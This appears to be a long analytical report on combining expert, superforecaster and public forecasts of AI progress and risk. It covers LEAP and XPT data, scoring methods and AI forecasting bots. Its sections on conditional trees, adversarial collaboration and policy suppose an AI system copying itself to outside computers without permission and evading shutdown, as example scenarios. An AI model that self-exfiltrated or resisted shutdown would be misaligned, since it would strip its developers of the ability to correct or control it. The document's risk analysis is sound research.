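If the experts' errors and the public's have a correlation of 0.4, the best weight for the public's forecast is about 20%, which makes the typical error 4% smaller than the experts' alone. Equal weights would make the combined forecast less accurate than the experts' own. The analyst doesn't need to find the exact weight, because any weight up to twice the best one gives a more accurate forecast than leaving the public out.

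The result depends on the size and direction of each group's bias. Suppose both groups also put AGI too late by 1 on the same scale, and the correlation of their other errors is 0.4. The best weight for the public is still 20%, but adding the public's forecast now cuts the typical error by only 2%, because averaging doesn't remove a bias both groups share. If the public's bias is twice as large as the experts' and in the same direction, the public should get no weight. If it is the same size but in the opposite direction, the public should get about 40% of the weight, which cuts the typical error by 28%.

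Experts have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the public usually expects less progress than experts do. The public therefore probably underestimates it even more, so the analyst should leave the public's estimates out of forecasts of next year's models. Nobody knows which way either group is biased about the date of AGI.

A more convenient version of the rule for yes-or-no questions is that the weaker group helps only if the mean squared difference between the two groups' forecasts is larger than the gap between their Brier scores. On one set of ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives a Brier score of 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.145 for the median of a public survey with at least 40 answers per question. The gap is 0.034, so the public could improve the forecast only if the two medians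 typically differed by more than √0.034, or 18 percentage points. If they typically differed by 25 points, the best weight for the public would be 23%, and the pooled Brier score would be 0.108, only slightly better than the superforecasters' own.

How the analyst summarises the public's answers can matter more than whether she includes them. The mean of the same public answers scored 0.159, considerably worse than the median, while the superforecasters' mean and median scored almost the same.

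### How accurate the public has been

The XPT's organisers also surveyed the public. Williams, who wrote up part of the results with them, says the sample consisted of college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, who answered some of the tournament's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that these graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

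This is a good reason not to rely on one graduate's forecast, but it doesn't settle whether to include the graduates as a group. Pooling made the XPT participants' forecasts much more accurate, and it might do the same for the graduates'. To apply the inclusion rule, the analyst needs the error of the graduates' median and its correlation with the other groups' errors.

Laypeople did much better in a tournament led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and described in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023). In 2020, 86 teams of social scientists forecast up to 12 measures of American society month by month for a year, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. A sample of 802 laypeople made the same kind of forecasts after seeing the same historical data. On average, the scientists were no more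 accurate than the laypeople, though they did better on four of the 12 measures (life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of gender bias).

That comparison used the errors of individual laypeople, and averaging their forecasts could have reduced those errors. When the researchers drew a trend line through each group's forecasts, the lines overlapped on six measures. The scientists' line was closer to the truth on five others, and the laypeople's on one, so the scientists may have had a small advantage. The forecasts also covered the first year of the pandemic, when past data were an unusually poor guide.

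The two results are compatible. The scientists in Grossmann's tournament were mainly experts in explaining society, and most had no special skill at forecasting it, while more than half of the XPT's participants were superforecasters. Giving laypeople the past data also removed part of the scientists' advantage. The most accurate scientists had studied the measure they were forecasting, used simple models and started from earlier data. For AI, this suggests comparing the public with the particular experts on a panel, rather than assuming that expertise always helps.

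### Where LEAP's groups disagree

LEAP's experts and superforecasters have similar AGI timelines. The superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050, both conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The groups differ more on other questions. The first two rows of the table come from Murphy and colleagues' 2025 surveys, and the rest come from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey.

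| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of 2040 sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| AI's impact by 2040, where 8 is like electricity and 9 like agriculture | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Expect AI to be good for the US overall in the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
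| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

No group always expects the most progress. Superforecasters expect the fewest driverless cars but the most AI-discovered drugs. Across the 2025 questions with a clear direction of progress, Murphy and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish superforecasters from experts on 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%.

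The last three rows measure values as well as forecasts. Two people can expect the same technology and still disagree about whether it will be good for the country, because one cares more about growth and the other about secure jobs. So the gap between 42.0% and 69.8% could mean that the public expects worse outcomes or that it judges the same outcomes more harshly. The superforecasters' optimism deserves extra weight only to the extent that it is a forecast. On relationships, the public agrees with the experts, and the superforecasters differ from both.

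The institute could separate the two by describing a fixed outcome, such as AI doing a third of office work while unemployment rises by two percentage points, and asking each group how good or bad that would be. It could then ask separately for the probability of that outcome.

### Sorting the public by accuracy

Careless answers could also explain some of the gap between the public and the experts. Members of the public spent a median of 29 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. To check this, Murphy and colleagues took accuracy scores that some of the public participants had earned in other studies and, for each LEAP question, calculated the rank correlation between those scores and the participants' forecasts.

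The correlations were all weak, between −0.2 and 0.27, and even the strongest explains only about 7% of the variation in ranks. Less accurate people tended to expect somewhat more progress on driverless cars and drug discovery, and somewhat less AI investment and AI companionship. Dropping the least accurate people would move the public's forecasts on cars and drugs slightly further from the experts' forecasts, so low effort doesn't seem to be why the public expects less progress.

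An analyst could still use such scores to pick a more accurate public sample. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that personal traits measured by tests help predict who will forecast well when there is little past performance to judge by, but that past performance becomes the better predictor as it accumulates. The selected people would no longer represent the public, so the analyst shouldn't also use them to find out what risks the public will accept.

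### Experts or superforecasters

The usual argument for experts is that they know the field, but whether they do depends on how the organisers choose them. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only a small fraction of the participants, but if he is right, the XPT's results may be weak evidence about a panel like LEAP. Of LEAP's 76 industry experts, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and its computer scientists have a median of 7,100 citations.

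Experts also have a stake in the answer. Company staff may own shares that rise with expectations of AI, and safety researchers have built careers on its dangers. In the XPT, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes these figures from the tournament's report. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that those who joined were unusually open to strange ideas, though nobody has tested this.

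LEAP gives some evidence that such interests don't move the medians much. If company staff exaggerated, their forecasts should show more progress than economists' forecasts do, but when Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. About 28% of the participating experts had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among those invited, and giving them less weight hardly changed the results. But the groups are small enough that the comparisons could miss a moderate difference, and staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered.

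Superforecasters have a good forecasting record, mainly on geopolitics, and they have less at stake. Their weakness on AI may be their choice of base rate. McCluskey reports that many superforecasters in 2022 took recent progress for the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Sceptics also recalled that the internet had affected economic growth less than people predicted. "New technologies usually disappoint" is a reasonable starting point, but so is "AI benchmark scores have been rising quickly", and forecasting skill isn't enough to choose between them. Superforecasters seem willing to revise their views. Among people who answered both LEAP's first survey and the spring 2026 one, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 0.39 points on the ten-point scale, and experts by 0.20.

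Giving experts and superforecasters equal weight seems best for most questions. They were about equally accurate in the XPT overall, and when two groups are similarly accurate, the exact weights matter little. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8, equal weights reduce the squared error by 10% compared with using one group alone, and a 70:30 split reduces it by 8%. An analyst could reasonably give more weight to experts on benchmark questions that resolve within a year or two, where they have done somewhat better, and to superforecasters on questions about elections, laws and wars.

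The weights matter a great deal when the groups are far apart. In the XPT, the experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. Equal weights give 1.7%, which neither group believes. The groups disagreed mainly about what AGI would do, rather than whether it would arrive. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median rose only to 1%. Neither a record of forecasting geopolitics nor knowledge of how to train a model helps much in judging what AGI would do, so the analyst should publish both groups' estimates.

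### Dividing the work between experts and a crowd

An organiser can give each group the task it does best instead of asking them all the same question. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed one such design in its 2020 paper *Future Indices*. Experts break a large question into measurable indicators and judge how strongly each one bears on the question. A wider crowd then forecasts the indicators.

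Suppose the labour department official from the section on writing questions wants to know whether AI is displacing office workers faster than past trends imply. Experts choose three indicators for 2028 and give each a weight. The crowd forecasts each indicator. She then measures how far each forecast is from the past trend and divides that gap by the trend's usual error. Positive numbers mean more displacement.

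| Indicator | Trend | Crowd's forecast | Usual error | Departure from trend | Experts' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours assisted by AI | 12% | 15% | 3 points | +1.0 | 50% |
| Change in office employment since 2025 | −4% | −5% | 2 points | +0.5 | 30% |
| Change in entry-level hiring since 2025 | −10% | −6% | 8 points | −0.5 | 20% |

The weighted total is +0.55, so the crowd expects somewhat more displacement than the trend implies. She can score the crowd's forecasts in 2028, but no outcome will show that the experts chose the right weights. If they had given hours 20% and hiring 50%, the same forecasts would give a total of only +0.10. She should therefore publish the three forecasts along with the total.

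LEAP has built questions from experts' answers in a similar way. In the first survey, the institute asked panelists to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. It sorted the answers into seven limitations, such as shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the next survey, it asked what percentage of the expert panelists would consider each one serious in 2030.

However, choosing indicators is partly a value judgement. A panel of economists might track wages and output but leave out personal relationships, which two-thirds of LEAP's public participants expect AI to damage. So the public should help choose which outcomes to track, and experts can then work out how to measure them.

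### Citizens' panels

A one-off poll is a poor way to learn what risks people will accept, because many respondents have never thought about the question. Their answers could also depend heavily on wording, as college graduates' estimates of extinction risk did (see the section on writing questions). A citizens' panel gives people time to think. Organisers invite people by lottery and select a group that resembles the population. Experts who disagree with one another brief the members and answer their questions. The members then discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator and vote on recommendations.

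Belgium held a panel of this kind in early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council. Sixty randomly selected residents discussed AI over three weekends. In 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a public forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta and Cohere. Company involvement makes it more likely that someone will act on the results, but it also gives firms a chance to keep awkward questions off the agenda, such as whether to release a product at all.

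A public panel is most useful for judging risks rather than forecasting them. The organisers can give it the forecasters' range, for example a 1% to 5% chance of a certain accident, and ask what would justify a risk that large and who should bear it. Members may reject the forecasts or say that no benefit would be enough, and the panel's report should record this.

A 50:50 vote on a panel of 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, even if the lottery was fair and everyone invited took part. Whoever picks the speakers can also influence the result. Organisers can check for this by running two panels with different speakers and comparing the recommendations.

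### A worked example

Suppose the official is now deciding whether to fund retraining for ride-hailing drivers. She could proceed as follows.

1. A citizens' panel says which outcome worries it, here drivers losing their work, and experts turn this into a measurable question. They choose whether driverless cars will provide at least 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030.
2. Experts, superforecasters and a public sample forecast separately.
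3. Before seeing the forecasts, an analyst sets the weights, using the inclusion rule on questions that have already resolved. Suppose she gives experts and superforecasters half each, because the public's errors on those questions were larger and closely followed the experts'.
4. The citizens' panel hears what retraining costs and what happens to drivers without it, then votes on how likely the outcome must be to justify the programme. Suppose it says 30%.
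5. The official publishes every group's number next to the pooled one, with the panel's threshold on a separate line.

In LEAP's forecasts, the median expert gave driverless cars a 50% chance of reaching 20% of trips, while the typical superforecaster and member of the public gave them about a 25% chance.

| | Chance of at least 20% driverless trips in 2030 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% | 50% |
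| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| Public | 25% | 0% |
| **Pooled forecast** | **37.5%** | |
| Citizens' panel: fund retraining above | 30% | |

The pooled forecast is above the panel's 30% threshold, so the official should fund the programme. A reader who trusts only superforecasters would decide differently. But the pooled forecast stays above 30% as long as experts get more than a fifth of the weight, so the official doesn't have to settle exactly how much to trust each group. If the panel had set the threshold at 40%, she would have to settle that, and she could start with a small pilot while the analyst finds out why the experts expect so many more driverless cars.

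## Forecasts that resolve too late to score

In 2030 the official can check the forecasts about driverless cars, but she can't check forecasts about the largest possible effects of AI. Most people who forecast whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 will die before the question resolves, and if AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Other questions never resolve, such as what would have happened if a government had not passed an AI law. Forecasters who don't expect to be scored have less reason to work hard, and prediction markets don't solve this problem because few traders will tie up money for decades.

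### Forecasts after 25 years

Few people have recorded long-range forecasts in a form that can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, which is easy to check (there were about 6.1 billion). It also quotes a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, which is harder to check because the forecast didn't specify how much data or how reliably. Open Philanthropy adds that the information needed to judge a forecast may be secret or no longer reliably measured.

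The best evidence comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which Astral Codex Ten calls the "lone bright spot" in research on long-term forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them subject specialists and the rest well-educated generalists. He asked how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

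The table gives the Brier scores. The base-rate row shows the score for giving every country the same probability, set to the rate at which the event later happened. No forecaster could have known that rate in advance, so this is a demanding comparison.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
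| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but both groups still beat the base rate at 25 years. The nuclear specialists did best. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% among the generalists. Border specialists had no advantage over generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the causes of nuclear proliferation may be better understood than those of border changes, because building a bomb depends on engineering while changing a border depends on politics.

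This shows that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible for some questions, but it is weak evidence about AI. Only three countries changed their nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the first two did so in the same year, so the specialists' lead rests on two or three independent events. The researchers also chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, whereas AI capabilities have changed quickly.

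The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Specialists gave it a 5% chance by 2007 and 11% by 2022, while generalists gave 13% and 18%. None were used by either date, so the specialists scored better. But both groups gave about 30% by 2047 and 40% by 2097, so the specialists' better record doesn't help us choose a long-run forecast. A nuclear war before 2007 would also have reversed their ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the generalists 0.73 (lower is better).

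One thing a scorer can check without waiting is whether a person's forecasts for different periods fit together. If an event has a constant yearly probability f, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war therefore adds up to 63% over a century. People in Tetlock's study mostly raised their probabilities too little as the period got longer, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. Similarly, a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe per decade adds up to about 14% over 75 years. Someone who says 2% for the next decade but only 3% for the next 75 years must either expect the risk to fall sharply soon or correct one of her numbers. Failing this check is a reason to doubt a forecast, although a forecast that passes may still be wrong.

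### Whether short-run skill carries over

If people who forecast well over three years also forecast well to 2100, we could use their short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute could look for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts in the XPT, because the same people had answered short-run questions and estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

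The test could easily have missed a moderate link between skill and worry, because accuracy on 38 questions is partly luck. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but skill explains only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy. We should then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the test would miss the link about half the time. The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will give a better measure of skill. But even a clear correlation would show only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

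Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. We therefore can't rely on debate to bring the two groups' estimates together, or on short-run scores to choose between them. Researchers have developed three partial substitutes for the missing outcome.

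### Reciprocal scoring

One substitute is to score people against each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following steps.

1. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Each team researches the question and discusses it internally.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
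4. The organiser pays her more the smaller the squared distance between her prediction and that median.

If she expects the other team to work hard and have no particular bias, her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this makes accuracy a Schelling point, an answer that people can settle on without communicating.

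Forecasters could also settle on an inaccurate answer. If asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all enter zero and collect the prize. This stops working if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the research regardless, because the others can then match her answer only by doing the research too. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers, so the organiser should keep team membership anonymous or use more than two teams.

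A forecaster may also leave out something she knows because she doubts the other team knows it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has found the article should take it into account. But this works only for information that others can find, so an engineer who has seen the test results of an unreleased AI model would still do best to ignore them.

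Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly divided people into three groups. In the ordinary scoring group, the five most accurate people won $100 each. In the reciprocal scoring group, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the lottery group, they went to five people drawn at random. The best guesses of the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. When the researchers scored people's whole ranges as well as their best guesses, reciprocal scoring produced about two-thirds as much improvement over the lottery group as ordinary scoring did.

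So comparing forecasts with those of skilled people can motivate forecasters almost as well as comparing them with the actual outcome. The experiment doesn't show that this works for distant events. Superforecasters had good data for forecasting an oil price less than four weeks ahead, so predicting their answer was nearly the same task as predicting the price.

A second study used the method on questions that can't be resolved. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

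Agreement of this kind is reassuring only if the teams don't share a bias. Both teams also forecast deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts could be checked. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. That was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, so the miss alone isn't alarming. But for 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who had privately expected the true numbers would have lost money by reporting them.

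The same thing could easily happen with AI risk. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk of a catastrophe is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 2%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 2%. If she also cares about being right, she will report a number in between, such as 6.5% if the prize matters three times as much to her. The method therefore discourages forecasters from disagreeing with the majority, and on AI the majority of skilled forecasters has often been too cautious. In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small.

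An organiser should at least avoid scoring experts against superforecasters. Experts in the XPT put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, but if they had been paid for predicting the superforecasters' median, their most profitable answer would have been 0.4%. It would be better to split each group in half and score the halves against each other. This would reward effort and keep the disagreement between groups visible, though it wouldn't show which group is right.

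In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring for other questions that have no objective answer, including how much resolving a short-run question would reveal about a distant one.

### Conditional trees

Two forecasters can give the same long-run probability for opposite reasons. Tetlock and colleagues imagine one who, in 1997, gives North Korea a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons if it does. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the weapons if it does. Both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea at 18%. Once it is clear that the country will survive, the first should raise that forecast to 90% and the second only to 20%.

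A conditional tree uses early events in this way to break up a long-run forecast. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues mention a Forecasting Research Institute project that builds such trees from AI experts' forecasts to find the branches most informative about AI risk.

Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. She gives a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers without permission, and says this would raise her estimate to 30%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate has to fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Her estimate would move by 20 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second, so the expected shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points.

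For comparison, if an oracle told her whether the catastrophe will happen, her estimate would move by 90 points with a probability of 10% and by 10 points with a probability of 90%, an expected shift of 18 points. The early event looks less informative relative to the oracle under the log score. The oracle would reduce her expected log penalty from 0.325 to zero, while learning about the early event would reduce it only to 0.281, about 14% of the oracle's reduction.

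She then looks for a second event on each branch. If an AI system copies itself, she might give a 40% chance that its developers can't shut it down within a month. Her estimate would rise from 30% to 60% if they can't, and fall to 10% if they can.

| What happens by 2030 | Probability | Her risk estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI copies itself and developers can't shut it down within a month | 8% | 60% |
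| AI copies itself and developers shut it down in time | 12% | 10% |
| AI doesn't copy itself | 80% | 5% |

The three estimates, weighted by the probability of each path, average 10%, as they must. The tree also accounts for connected events, because she estimates the chance of each event given the outcomes that precede it in the tree. But ten yes-or-no events would produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths, so she can include only a few of the most informative events.

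In 2030 a scorer can check the probabilities in the middle column but not the estimates on the right. As with the licensing law in the section on writing questions, the tree also doesn't show that preventing an early event would reduce the risk. Its main benefit is that she has committed in advance to how her estimate would change. If an AI system escapes its developers' control and she still says 10%, she has to explain why she no longer accepts the estimate she gave for that case.

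### Adversarial collaboration

In adversarial collaboration, people who disagree search for such events together. Rosenberg and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, while the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. They read, debated and forecast for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

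The two groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Between the start and the end, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's small drop may have had little to do with the debate, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk was getting more attention after GPT-4's release.

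Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought powerful AI will probably arrive this century, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about how long AI will take to go far beyond human abilities in all relevant fields, and about how dangerous it will be. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts were much closer for a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

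One of the best short-run questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

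There is a mathematical reason why the expected change is so small. A forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, so

risk if the event happens ≤ current risk / probability of the event

A sceptic whose forecast is 0.12% and who gives some event a 10% chance can't go above 1.2% if it happens. Only an event he considers less than about 0.6% likely could raise his forecast to the concerned group's 20%. The sceptics therefore expect to change their forecasts little, almost by definition. If the concerned group is right about which events are likely, the sceptics may change theirs far more than they expect. Rosenberg and colleagues also propose calculating how far each side would move if the other side's probabilities for the early events were correct.

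Many commonly debated questions, including those about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, would hardly have changed either group's estimate of the risk. So LEAP's forecasts of benchmarks and revenue may be quite informative about timelines but do little to settle the dispute about catastrophe. However, twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent everyone, and other groups might find better questions.

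### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They think governments should rely on a probability only if a sound method produced it. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI to support an estimate. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves forecasters' own judgement, which may be no more than a guess.

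They also argue that a government can't legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it restricts the release of open AI models, for example, it burdens particular people and owes them a reason. More than two years later they reissued the essay and wrote in a preface that the latest estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

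After eight weeks of discussion, two groups of careful people gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than 160, and we can't yet tell from any track record which is closer to the truth.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid relying on probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose it values avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, and a proposed safeguard would reduce the risk by a hundredth of its current level. If the safeguard costs $50 billion, it is worth having when the risk is above 0.5%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, which is just as hard to justify as a claim that it is higher. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restricting people requires a better justification than leaving them alone. That principle is reasonable, but it is a value judgement and doesn't change how large the risk is.

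The government can also use the whole range of forecasts from the adversarial collaboration, instead of choosing a single number, and see which decisions would change within that range.

| Cost of the safeguard | Worth having if the risk is above | At the sceptics' 0.12% | At the concerned group's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| $50 billion | 0.5% | No | Yes |
| $3 trillion | 30% | No | No |

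Both groups should support the cheapest safeguard and reject the most expensive one, so the government can decide on those two without knowing which group is right. Several of the sceptics did regard their own low estimates as worryingly high. Weighing safeguards this way becomes less reliable as the potential harm grows, because a large enough harm can make almost any precaution look worthwhile even at a tiny probability, and forecasters can't reliably tell 0.1% from 0.001%.

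Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters most for the safeguard in the middle row, because that decision depends entirely on whose estimate the government believes. The government could instead plan for scenarios, drafting the rules now and bringing them into force only if independent testers find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. It could then give the people whom the rules restrict a reason based on something that had happened, and both groups have already said that such a finding would matter to them. The first clear demonstration could come too late for the rules to help, so the government should choose a trigger that is likely to occur well before any serious harm.

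## AI systems as forecasters

Companies and hobbyists now build forecasting systems from large language models, and the best systems predict elections, oil prices and product launches about as well as skilled people do. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. It is much less clear whether such systems can forecast AI progress.

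### From a question to a probability

The system that the investment firm Bridgewater describes in *AIA Forecaster* works in five steps, and other leading systems use similar ones.

1. Several copies of a model research the question separately. Each searches a news database and uses what it finds to choose its next search.
2. Each copy reasons from the evidence, usually starting with a base rate.
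3. Each copy gives a probability. The answers can vary a lot, because one copy may miss an important article and another may start from the wrong base rate.
4. A supervising model compares the copies' reasoning, runs more searches to settle their disagreements and gives a combined forecast.
5. A formula corrects the combined forecast for the models' tendency to stay too close to 50%.

The extra searches in the fourth step matter. When Bridgewater's researchers had a model read the forecasts and choose a final number without searching further, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

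The fifth step is a form of extremising. A factor of √3 (about 1.7) moves a combined forecast of 65% to about 75%. Bridgewater's researchers report large gains from such corrections, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) found that this factor made another set of forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154. Developers should therefore estimate the factor from their own system's resolved questions.

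Developers can also test a system on old questions, giving it only news from before the outcome. These tests are easy to get wrong because the answer may be in the model's training data or on a web page that someone updated later. Questions that nobody can answer yet make a fairer test.

### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench, the benchmark from the section on scoring, has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For the second half, entrants in the main competition can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

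In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The top system, from Cassi AI, became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, that chance was between 14% and 16%.

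These results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference. By August 2026, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024 had resolved. *The copier line* estimates that their Brier score on these was 0.017 better than the market's (95% range 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's score was 0.022 better than the market's on the questions it answered (95% range 0.006 to 0.040). These ranges overlap so much that either could be the better forecaster.

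### Professionals against bots

Metaculus compares people and AI systems, which it calls bots, on the same new questions. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters with strong records answered 99 questions that the bots also faced. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't join the team through luck on the shared ones. It then pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. When such a question resolves yes, the bot team's score is

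100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. The table's last column shows what each average score would mean on a question where the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% probability.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals' probability if the bots gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 56% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
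| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 50.1% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935, so there is no real evidence that they were better. That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the tournament could have missed a modest lead for either team. As individuals, professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, compared with nine in spring.

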